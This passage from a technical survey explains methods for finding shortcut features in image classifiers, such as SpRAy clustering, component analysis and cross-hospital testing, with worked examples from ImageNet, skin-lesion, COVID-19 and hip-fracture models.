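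For example, take six horse photographs and shrink each map to just two cells, the middle of the picture and the bottom left corner. Suppose the corner's share of the relevance is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in the first three maps, and 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 in the other three. With $k = 2$, each map's nearest neighbours are the other two in its own group, so

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 2 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

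The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The jump after the second one is called the eigengap, and it indicates two groups.

Real groups are rarely this separate. Suppose the classifier used both the horse and the tag in the third photograph, so that the corner's share is 0.40 instead of 0.15. The nearest neighbours of the third photograph's map are now the second and fourth maps, which adds a link between the groups. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero, but the big jump still comes after the second, so the analysis indicates two groups.

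Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of $L$, which makes classes of different sizes comparable. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group, and a method called t-SNE can draw the groups in two dimensions. Finally, a person looks at the groups.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

For the linear classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe four strategies:

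- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in an upright picture
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- detecting a source tag in a wide picture

The tag probably accounts for two groups because shrinking tall and wide pictures to the same grid puts it in different cells. The groups therefore reflect where the relevance lies, and a person has to notice that two of them have the same cause.

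Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by scene and colour and did not reveal the tag. The largest eigengap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The same was true of the network's maps for horses.

Since the researchers already knew about the tag, finding it again was mainly a check on the method. The new discovery came from the neural network's maps for "aeroplane", which had unusually large eigengaps. One small group of these maps highlighted the top and bottom borders of the picture. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

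The borders came from preparing the images. The network needs square inputs, so they had filled the missing area of each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. For an aeroplane in the sky, this produces plain blue bands.

They tested the suspicion by changing the padding. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane photographs. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less than plain random colours did. In photographs of other things, sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides.

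However, most of the relevance for aeroplanes lay on the aeroplanes themselves, so the network did not depend mainly on the borders. SpRAy had found a shortcut that nobody had planted, and it was weaker than those in the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues.

In terms of the four steps of detection, the eigengap flags a class and the clustering isolates a group of images. People still have to name what the images have in common, confirm that the model relies on it, and judge whether it is a valid basis for the task. The eigenvalues don't help with that judgement, because they don't indicate whether a group of maps centred on riders is more or less suspicious than a group centred on tags.

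Editing a suspected feature is a better test of whether a model uses it than comparing images with and without it, because something else may also differ between those images. Both models did better on horse photographs with hurdles, but according to the maps, only the linear classifier used the hurdles. The network's maps highlighted the horse, which in these pictures was usually in mid-jump and facing the camera.

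### From 20 classes to 1,000

With 20 classes, a person can look at every set of eigenvalues. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet by ranking them automatically. For each class they made several clusterings $C$, and computed a separability score $R(C)$ that is high if the clusters lie far apart compared with the spread inside each one. The class score is the average over the set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings:

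$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C).$$

The researchers then looked through the top-ranked classes and found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes, and mannequin heads above stoles.

To check the ranking, they inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of an artifact. In the other two sets the score was almost useless, and even some of the lowest-ranked classes contained artifacts. An auditor can therefore start with the high-scoring classes but can't assume that the low-scoring ones are free of artifacts.

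SpRAy also missed a planted artifact in a test on handwritten digits. The researchers trained ten networks, each time colouring 20% of the examples of one digit. SpRAy separated the coloured examples for six of the ten digits. Some of the other networks had barely learned the colour, so there was little to find. But the network trained with coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for eights, and SpRAy's score for it was still close to zero.

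Harmless clusters can also score high. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third, which showed men's bare upper bodies, looked like a shortcut. Anders and colleagues conclude that the final decision needs human judgement, which is sometimes debatable. For example, they class the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles as an artifact, although in many of those pictures nothing else identifies the object as a jigsaw.

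A distinct cluster also doesn't prove that the network relies on the feature it shows. The garbage-truck watermark formed a clear group with high relevance, but adding it to every validation image lowered accuracy only slightly. The watermark may still have helped the network recognise garbage trucks, since this test only measures whether it misleads the network about other pictures. Alternatively, the network may have ignored the watermark even though the maps highlighted it.

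Anders and colleagues tested whether unusual images could be found directly in a network's activations, without the maps. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplanes in another dataset. An existing method for finding outliers in activations did barely better than chance, with an AUC just above 0.5. The same method scored 1.0 when the patch was on pictures of other things that the researchers had mislabelled as aeroplanes. A correctly labelled aeroplane with a patch still produces activations much like those of other aeroplanes, so it hardly stands out.

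### Small groups and complex features

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, gave SpRAy a harder task. Many methods for correcting a faulty network need to know which images contain the shortcut, and the researchers tested whether SpRAy could supply these labels. They used five datasets:

- Squares: synthetic images in which the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
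- Smiling: photographs of celebrities, with a watermark that is usually more opaque on smiling faces.
- Blond: photographs from the same collection, in which the person's sex predicts hair colour.
- Camelyon17: microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer, in which the colour cast reveals the hospital.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, in which size predicts the stage.

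Every dataset but the last has two versions, with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the class in 98% of images, which leaves two groups of ten exceptions each. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split and the other contains ten exceptions. The rare groups in Follicles are larger, with 125 and 114 images.

The table shows what share of the images that SpRAy assigned to each rare group belonged there.

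| Dataset | Shortcut | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background brightness | 100% and 82% | 100% |
| Smiling | Watermark opacity | 20% and 58% | No usable labels |
| Blond | Sex | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17 | Colour cast | 73% in one class, no usable labels in the other | 82% |
| Follicles (one version) | Follicle size | 76% and 63% | |

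The 20% for Smiling means that only six of the 30 unsmiling faces SpRAy assigned to the opaque-watermark group had an opaque watermark. This is surprising because SpRAy became known for finding a tag in horse photographs. However, that tag was either present or absent, whereas every face in this dataset has a watermark in the same place and only its opacity varies.

Even these figures are optimistic for an auditor who doesn't know what the shortcut is. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce their results. But labelling every image is a stricter test than finding a shortcut. A group in which only a fifth of the faces have an opaque watermark is useless for correcting a network,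 but it might still make someone suspicious.

Delzer and Bender attribute the failures partly to the tiny groups. Ten images may be too varied to form a recognisable pattern, and chance features can stand out more. In Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and the maps clustered by the bar instead of the colour cast. In Blond, they often clustered by background colour. The researchers treat these features as distractions, though an auditor might consider them useful findings. The bar happened to occur in only one class, so the network could have learned to use it, but they did not test whether it had.

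Group size can't be the whole explanation, though. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, each of the two hospitals supplied 250 images of healthy tissue, and only about two thirds of SpRAy's labels for these images were correct, when guessing would get half right. In the asymmetric version of Blond, the people without blond hair were 250 women and 250 men, and SpRAy still gave no usable labels.

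A person's sex shows in many features, such as hairstyle, beard, make-up and chin shape, so the maps may have no single pattern in common. The Blond networks also relied less on their shortcut. Their accuracy on their worst group was about 40%, compared with 2% and 12% for the Squares networks.

### Where the relevance lies

Part of the difficulty comes from comparing maps cell by cell. Suppose half of the relevance in a horse photograph goes to a tag that covers four of the 400 cells. Each of the four then holds an eighth of the total, and because the tag is always in the same corner, the maps of tagged photographs look very similar. If the same half goes to a colour cast spread evenly over the picture, each cell gets only about a thousandth, which is easily lost among the much larger differences caused by horses standing in different places. A diffuse shortcut can also overlap with the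 valid evidence, as exposure does in the knee X-rays, and then the maps look alike whichever the network used. The same would apply to the signs of race in chest X-rays, which are spread over the image.

The aeroplane borders suited the method because the plain blue areas were always at the top and bottom. For the coloured digits, Anders and colleagues had to keep separate relevance scores for red, green and blue instead of adding them up, as researchers usually do.

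SpRAy handled background brightness in Squares best of all, even though brightness is as diffuse as a colour cast. There, Delzer and Bender clustered relevance scores for the units of a layer inside the network instead of pixel maps. Different units can respond to different features in the same place. For Squares, a middle layer gave clearer groups than one near the output, while layers close to the output usually worked best for the other datasets. Anders and colleagues had also found that simple artifacts such as the grey border separated best at the input, and more complex ones deeper in the network.

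Delzer and Bender needed a lot of trial and error to choose the layer, and groups from a deep layer are harder to interpret. The engineer could see at a glance that a group of pixel maps highlights the corner of an X-ray. A deep layer gives her no such picture, so she must work out what the X-rays in each group have in common.

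## Finding components inside ImageNet and medical classifiers and then naming them

The engineer could make a deep layer easier to interpret by splitting its activations into components, which are directions that each account for part of what the layer does. She would name each component only after looking at the X-rays that score highest on it.

### The parts of a hummingbird score

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes in this way for features that make a network predict a class even when the object is missing. They call these features harmful. For example, a bird feeder alone can make a network predict "hummingbird".

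Their method uses the last layer before the class scores. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in this layer and $w_k$ holds the weights of class $k$, multiplying them entry by entry gives

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x).$$

The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ add up to the class score, apart from a constant. If a unit has zero weight for the class, its entry is zero.

The researchers then apply principal component analysis to the training images of the class. This finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, ordered by how much the images vary along them. If $\bar{\psi}_k$ is the class average and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, the contribution of component $l$ to the score is

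$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1} \cdot v_l)\,\big((\psi_k(x) - \bar{\psi}_k) \cdot v_l\big),$$

and the score is the sum of all the contributions plus a constant.

For example, suppose the layer has two units, the average hummingbird photograph has $\bar{\psi} = (3, 1)$, and a photograph with a feeder has $\psi = (4, 5)$. The difference is $(1, 4)$. Its projection onto the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ is 3.2, and multiplying this by the sum of the direction's entries, 1.4, gives a contribution of 4.48. Its projection onto $(-0.6, 0.8)$ is 2.6, which gives a contribution of $2.6 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. Adding both contributions to the average photograph's score of 4 gives 9. If the first component represents the feeder, the feeder accounts for about half of the score.

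The real layer had 2,048 units. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components that varied most. They generated a picture for each one by starting from a plain grey image and changing it in small steps to increase that component's contribution. They then kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. Generating pictures this way works only with a network trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the pictures from an ordinary network would be noise.

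A machine-learning researcher then looked at each component's generated picture, its five strongest training images and heatmaps for all six. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas away from the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. The researcher marked 337 of the 10,000 components, and a second person's check reduced these to 322, across 233 classes.

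An earlier method examined the five most influential single units of each class. It missed the bird feeder because the top units for hummingbirds responded to similar images, whereas perpendicular components are more varied.

To check that the marked features were harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million OpenImages photographs by a component's contribution and looked for ones that showed the feature without the object. Four networks, three of them ordinary, all labelled pictures of graffiti "freight car" and pictures of plants "koala". They also labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a "bee" class.

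The researchers collected 75 such pictures for each of 100 features and measured how well a network's class probability separated them from test images that did show the object. The network they had analysed had an average AUC of 0.630, so a picture without the object outscored a picture with it in about 37% of pairs. Three networks with higher accuracy, trained only on the 1,000 classes, scored between 0.80 and 0.88. These figures describe unusually misleading pictures, because the researchers included a picture only if it fooled at least two of the four networks. The analysed network was one of those four, which puts it at a disadvantage.

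The formula also makes it possible to remove a marked component's contribution whenever it is positive. In the two-unit example, this lowers the score from 9 to 4.52. In the analysed network, removing all the marked components raised the average AUC to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 57.4% to 56.8%. This is good evidence that the network relied on these components. The AUC is still well below 1, so other components probably carry some of the same features. For hummingbirds, parts of the feeder also appeared in a second component.

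The names were less reliable than the components. When Neuhaus and colleagues searched OpenImages with the "bird feeder" component, many of the results showed red flowers. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and the picture generated for the component also had flower-like features. "Bird feeder" was a reasonable name for what the training images showed, but an auditor who then tested the network only on feeders would have missed the component's response to flowers.

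### Rulers, pacemakers and brightness

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline for medical networks that looks for both unusual images and unusual units. They tested it on photographs of skin lesions (the ISIC2019 dataset), images from inside the digestive tract (HyperKvasir), chest X-rays (CheXpert) and electrical recordings of the heart (PTB-XL).

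For one class and one layer, they make a table with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Each entry is the unit's relevance to the prediction for that image. Comparing rows finds groups of images that the network handles alike, which is SpRAy applied inside the network. Comparing columns finds groups of units that matter for the same images. Suppose the relevances of three units on four melanoma photographs are $(4, 5, 0, 0)$, $(5, 4, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 6)$, and only the fourth photograph shows a ruler. The first two units have a cosine similarity of 0.96, while the third's similarity to each of them is almost zero. On a two-dimensional plot of all the units, the third would lie far from the others.

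A person then looks at the images for which the unusual units matter most and decides whether the feature those images share is a valid sign of disease. Pahde and colleagues recommend that developers and medical experts do this together, because unusual behaviour may also be a sound strategy that the network rarely uses.

The pipeline separated these artifacts:

- In skin photographs, rulers went with melanoma, sticking plasters with ordinary moles, and reflections and skin markings with benign keratosis (a harmless growth).
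- In images of the digestive tract, the instrument's insertion tube went with "no disease".
- In chest X-rays, pacemakers went with enlarged hearts.

Researchers already knew about most of these artifacts, and Pahde and colleagues had planted four more: a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, a timestamp, extra brightness and static noise. The experiments therefore mostly test whether the pipeline can separate known artifacts. It also found units that responded to white hair and to a blue tint, which they had not set out to study. Expert judgement matters for the blue tint because it could come from the camera or from the lesion itself, where blue colouring can be a sign of melanoma.

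Once someone has recognised an artifact in a few images, the pipeline uses those images to fit a concept vector, as in TCAV. It then ranks the other images by how far their activations extend along this vector. A person checks the highest-ranked images and corrects the labels, and the pipeline refits the vector.

The table shows how well such vectors ranked affected images in VGG16, one of the networks. Each cell gives the AUC, then the average precision. To compute average precision, one goes down the ranking, notes at each affected image what share of the images so far are affected, and averages these shares.

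| Layer | Ruler | Pacemaker | Timestamp | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0.99, 0.85 | 0.70, 0.16 | 0.97, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.97 |
| 7th | 1.00, 0.92 | 0.91, 0.62 | 0.93, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| 10th | 1.00, 0.93 | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.98, 0.74 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 13th | 1.00, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.82 | 0.98, 0.43 | 1.00, 1.00 |

The choice of layer matters a lot for pacemakers because the early layer barely separates them from everything else. A high AUC may not be enough to make the timestamp easy to find. If 10 of 1,000 images have a timestamp, an AUC of 0.98 means a stamped image ranks below about 20 clean ones on average, so a person would have to look through those first.

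Pahde and colleagues fitted these vectors with existing labels, so the figures measure how well the pipeline finds more examples of an artifact that someone has already named.

Two of the planted artifacts were harder to discover than the table suggests. One was static noise, which was present in half of the recordings from patients with a thickened heart muscle. The noisy recordings formed a coherent group, but it did not look unusual because it made up half of the class. The engineer has the same problem if most of her X-rays of severe arthritis carry the hospital tag, since the *untagged* ones would then look unusual. Pahde and colleagues therefore also examined the typical groups within each class, one of which contained the noisy recordings.

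Brightness was easy to isolate but hard to name. The network relied on it so heavily that its accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.52 when the researchers brightened every test X-ray. A single direction separated bright X-rays from the others almost perfectly, and the bright X-rays also formed a distinct group. But no unit stood out as unusual, and brightness was not apparent in the example images for the relevant units, even to the researchers who had added it.

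### Components that a network may not use

A network may have a component for a hospital tag without using it to grade arthritis. Neuhaus and colleagues partly account for this by multiplying activations by the class weights, and Pahde and colleagues do so by comparing relevances. Methods that decompose only the activations do not account for it.

*Representation Is Not Reliance*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests this with two vision models, one trained on data with a shortcut and one on data without it. Automated concept discovery in the first model produced candidate shortcut concepts, each defined by example image regions. The concepts predicted the label while the shortcut held but stopped being useful when the data changed.

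A search of the second model using the same examples found these concepts still there, as patterns that could be separated from the rest and that occupied coherent regions of the image. So finding a component for a shortcut is not enough to show that a model is faulty, because a model trained without the shortcut may encode it too. The concepts became predictive again when the test data paired them with the labels, but this partly reflects the data, since any encoded feature predicts the label in data where the two occur together.

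Interventions gave more direct evidence, since weakening the shortcut regions changed how much the model's predictions relied on them. The engineer needs a similar test for every component she finds, as do researchers who find that a diagnostic network encodes a patient's sex or race.

Interventions inside a network can also miss reliance. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, take an image and a copy with one visual cue removed, such as the background behind a bird. At one layer, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy. If $z$ is the class score for the original image, $z_{\text{removed}}$ the score for the copy and $z_l$ the score after the replacement at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes is

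$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_{\text{removed}}}.$$

Suppose removing the cue from the image lowers the score from 8 to 5. If the replacement at an early layer gives 5.3, $W_l$ is 0.9. If the same replacement at a later layer gives 7.7, $W_l$ is 0.1, although the network relies on the cue just as much. Wang and Lu found this decline across several datasets and network designs. By the later layers, the cue's influence has spread beyond its original location, so an engineer who edited only that location could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the cue.

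### Matching a direction to words

Looking at example images takes time, and people may disagree about what they see, so some methods name directions automatically. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEE, which uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, where a photograph of firefighters lies close to the word "firefighters".

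BEE starts with a linear classifier whose weights for each class are the representation of the class name. As the classifier learns from the training images, the weights drift towards whatever else helps it to predict the class. BEE then compares the new weights $w_k$ with the representation $e_c$ of each candidate phrase $c$:

$$s_{k,c} = w_k \cdot e_c - \min_{k'} w_{k'} \cdot e_c .$$

A phrase scores high if it is much closer to class $k$ than to the class it fits least. The direction named here is a set of class weights rather than a component found in the activations, but the same matching could name a component in a space shared with text.

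For the ImageNet class "fire truck", one of the phrases was "firemen". Păduraru and colleagues tested it by generating 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 pictures of a peafowl with firefighters. The classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, where it labelled 93.4% of the pictures "fire truck" although none contained one. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also fell, from 100% to 30.1%, so the problem was not confined to CLIP.

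Which wrong label the classifier gives matters as much as how often it is wrong. Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%, but only 37.2% of the pictures received the label BEE had predicted, "American lobster". The rest of the drop may come from the mere presence of other objects. For the firefighters, nearly all the errors matched BEE's prediction, so that case is a clear success.

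However, BEE can only find a shortcut that is among its candidate phrases. For images, a captioning model trained on everyday photographs writes captions, and a second program extracts keywords from them, keeping the top 256 at each of two phrase-length settings. A language model and a dictionary database then remove phrases related to the classes. The concept set is still finite, but software writes it instead of a radiologist.

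Each of these stages can lose the shortcut. A caption for a knee X-ray might not mention a small tag or the exposure. If it did, the keyword might not rank in the top 256, or the filter might classify it as part of the task and remove it. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, note more generally that any fixed vocabulary can bias an explanation and miss important parts of what a model computes.

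An auditor also can't tell from a high score how much a phrase matters. In written reports on chest X-rays, BEE linked "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every report raised the classifier's accuracy on "no finding" reports by only 2.1% and lowered its accuracy on reports with a finding by 2.2%.

### Directions without a good name

Even a complete vocabulary would not help if a component combines several features. The bone-spur vector that the engineer computed from tagged X-rays was $(0.48, 0.64, 0.6)$. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with the clean bone-spur direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and 0.6 with the tag direction $(0, 0, 1)$. Even with "hospital tag" on the list, a program that picks the closest phrase would call the vector "bone spur", which describes most of it but omits the shortcut.

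*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports that the contributions of shortcuts and valid evidence can be entangled, depending on the dataset and the model. Such mixtures also make a network harder to correct. When Pahde and colleagues removed the brightness direction from their VGG16 network, its accuracy on unaltered X-rays fell sharply, probably because they had also removed useful features.

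In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments that show the difference between a shortcut that is easy to name and one that isn't. They split a network's activations on small image patches into ten components per class. To find suspicious components, they nudged the activations of misclassified images towards the correct answer. A component is suspicious if the nudge tends to add it when the network has missed the class and remove it when the network has wrongly predicted the class. Another model, which doesn't need a fixed list of labels, then named the component from the 100 patches where it was strongest.

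On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the names fit the backgrounds. Components for landbirds received labels such as "bamboo", and components for waterbirds received "wave" and "sea". Suppressing the suspicious components raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%. Suppressing the same number of random components gave 43.7%.

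The second experiment used the celebrity photographs in which a person's sex predicts blond hair. The labels for one suspicious component were "human hair", "hair", "body hair" and similar terms. Vitry and colleagues think it responds to the shape and length of hair, and that other components respond to features such as eyeshadow or lips. Each of these features is partly related to sex, but no single component represents it, and none had a correlation with it above 0.4.

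Suppressing the suspicious components still raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Suppressing random components gave 45.4% on average, but results varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak. The suspicious components probably carried part of the shortcut, even though their names did not identify it.

The name "hair" could even reassure an auditor, since a network that classifies hair colour should use hair. She might not learn much from suppressing the component either. Vitry and colleagues could see the improvement because they had labels for each person's sex, so they could measure accuracy separately for blond men. Without those labels, the auditor would have seen only that overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.9%, and might have concluded that the component was useful.

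## COVID-19 X-ray classifiers that failed at other hospitals

An auditor can test a model for shortcuts without knowing what they are, by using data from another hospital. A model that relies on a shortcut may do worse there.

In 2020, researchers reported many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. Developers had mostly published training instructions rather than trained networks, and the same instructions can produce different networks, so the team audited hundreds of networks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* (2021).

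### One source for each label

Few public X-rays of COVID-19 patients existed at the time, so developers took positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues followed the same practice in their first dataset. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers.

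With this arrangement, anything that differs between the two sources predicts the label. For example, radiographers mark the left or right side of an X-ray with a letter, and the style of this marker varied between the sources. A network that recognises the source can score almost perfectly without learning anything about the disease. Test images held back from the same two sources won't reveal this problem. Training the network to ignore the source doesn't fix it, because the source and the label carry the same information.

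In the second dataset, the negative X-rays came from one hospital, and the positive ones came from several hospitals over a different period. The dataset had looked safer because all its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish images fell further, from 0.995 on Spanish images to 0.70 on the first dataset.

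A difference in X-ray views between the datasets may have contributed to this. In the Spanish data, 58% of the COVID-19 X-rays but only 5% of the others used the anteroposterior view, in which the beam enters from the front. Hospitals often use this view for patients who are too ill to stand. In the American data, it was less common among the COVID-19 images (26%) than among the others (40%). A network that had learned from the Spanish data to associate this view with COVID-19 would therefore make errors on the American images.

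The researchers checked two other possible causes of the fall in AUC. Simpler networks had the same problem, so excessive complexity was not the cause. The label might also have meant different things in the two datasets, because published figures tend to show obvious disease, while many Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

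### From a warning to a list of features

DeGrave and colleagues first looked at attribution maps made with Expected Gradients, which works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many comparison images instead of using a single black one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Janizek told his department, the Allen School (2021), that a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many.

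They then trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators. Generator $G$ turns a negative X-ray into one that looks positive, and generator $F$ does the reverse. Two more networks try to tell the generated images from real ones, and the generators learn to fool them. On its own, this would allow $G$ to return any positive-looking X-ray, even one of a different patient. The training therefore also penalises changes that the other generator can't undo:

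$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_y \lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1 ,$$

where $x$ is a negative X-ray and $y$ a positive one. This encourages $G$ to keep the patient's anatomy and change only what distinguishes the two groups. A person can then compare $x$ with $G(x)$ and see the changes directly, without having listed any features beforehand.

The generators learned from the X-rays and not from the classifiers, so their changes show what a classifier *could* use. (Other researchers train the generator against the classifier itself.) To check whether their classifiers used the changed features, DeGrave and colleagues gave them the generated images, which the classifiers reliably assigned to the new class. This showed that the generators had changed features the classifiers relied on. But the generators had changed the lungs as well as the markers,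 so the test could not separate valid features from shortcuts.

The researchers edited X-rays by hand to test two of the suspected shortcuts.

| Feature | Attribution maps | Generated images | Edit by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side markers | Highlighted | Added or removed | Swapped between a positive and a negative X-ray |
| Arrows and other annotations | Highlighted | Added or removed | |
| Position of the patient | Highlighted shoulders and image edges | Borders made lighter or darker | Shoulders moved to the top corners |
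| Diaphragm and heart outline | Highlighted | | |
| Cloudiness of the lungs (a valid sign) | Sometimes highlighted | Increased or reduced | |

In one pair of X-rays, swapping the markers raised the log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to one in two. For the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%. Moving the shoulders in another negative X-ray raised its predicted probability of COVID-19 from about 0.001% to 0.8%.

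As a control, the researchers swapped or moved 1,000 random patches of the same size. At most four of these random edits had a larger effect than the real edit. This is much better evidence that the classifiers relied on a marker than seeing the marker highlighted. But the edits don't measure how much of the classifiers' overall performance came from markers, and the features that weren't edited are still only suspected shortcuts.

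*RoentMod* (2025), a later, related method, also uses a generator to modify chest X-rays. It looks for a different kind of shortcut, in which a model that predicts several diseases uses one of them as a stand-in for another.

### A hip-fracture model without a second hospital

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found shortcuts using 23,602 hip X-rays and records of 19 other variables from one hospital system in New York. Five variables described the patient, such as age and whether they had recently fallen, and 14 described hospital processes, such as the scanner used and whether a doctor had marked the order as urgent.

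An image model predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Models of the same kind could also predict every one of the other variables from the X-ray, including the type of scanner with an AUC of 1.00. (This perfect score is for recognising the scanner. The scanner did not predict fractures perfectly, contrary to the brief mention in *SHORTKIT-ML*. Even all the hospital variables together reached only 0.89.)

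To test whether the fracture model relied on such variables, the researchers kept all 207 X-rays with a fracture in the test set and paired each one with an X-ray without a fracture from a similar patient. If both groups come from the same scanners in the same proportions, recognising the scanner no longer helps the model predict fractures.

The model's AUC was 0.77 on random pairs and 0.76 on pairs matched for age and sex. It fell to 0.67 when the pairs were matched on all five patient variables, and to 0.52, indistinguishable from chance, when they were also matched on the hospital variables. So the model had learned almost nothing about fractures themselves, and a check limited to age and sex would have missed this.

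The simple model shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, used features learned from everyday photographs, and reduced them to ten numbers, so it may have been unable to detect many of the fractures. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an Australian model that first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept more detail. Its AUC stayed at 0.99, although there were fewer recorded variables to match on.

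To match patients, the engineer needs a list of variables but doesn't need to know what they look like in an X-ray. For example, the engineer could match patients by referring hospital without noticing the tag. But matching can miss the shortcut if the hospital's records don't include the relevant variable.

### When both hospitals have the same shortcut

Testing at a second hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut works differently there. Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 100 patients with COVID-19 and 100 without. One network classifies the X-rays using only the style of the side marker, and another uses only whether the X-ray was taken at the bedside.

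| | Hospital A (training) | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 patients with a round marker | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Other patients with a round marker | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| **AUC using only the marker** | **0.90** | **0.50** |
| COVID-19 patients X-rayed at the bedside | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other patients X-rayed at the bedside | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| **AUC using only the bedside X-ray** | **0.90** | **0.90** |

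The marker network fails at hospital B. The bedside network passes, although it uses no information about the lungs and misses all ten COVID-19 patients at each hospital who were well enough to walk to the X-ray room. Testing at more hospitals would reveal the problem only if some of them used bedside X-rays differently. Testing bedside and standing patients separately would reveal it, because the AUC would be 0.5 in each group, but someone would first have to think of splitting the patients this way.

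DeGrave and colleagues warn that shortcuts present in both datasets can also raise a classifier's external performance. Networks that they trained to recognise a patient's sex or the X-ray view still had AUCs of at least 0.949 on the other dataset, so a COVID-19 classifier could detect these features there too. The view probably didn't help their COVID-19 classifiers on the other dataset, since its connection with COVID-19 was reversed. But the difference in patient positioning was present in both datasets, so it may partly explain why the classifiers still had an AUC of 0.76. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease, which is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external performance came from shared shortcuts.

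Chest drains are a real example of a shared shortcut. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained a network on Stanford X-rays to detect pneumothorax, then tested it on X-rays from Stanford and the NIH. They varied how many of the test patients with pneumothorax had a drain, while none of those without pneumothorax had one.

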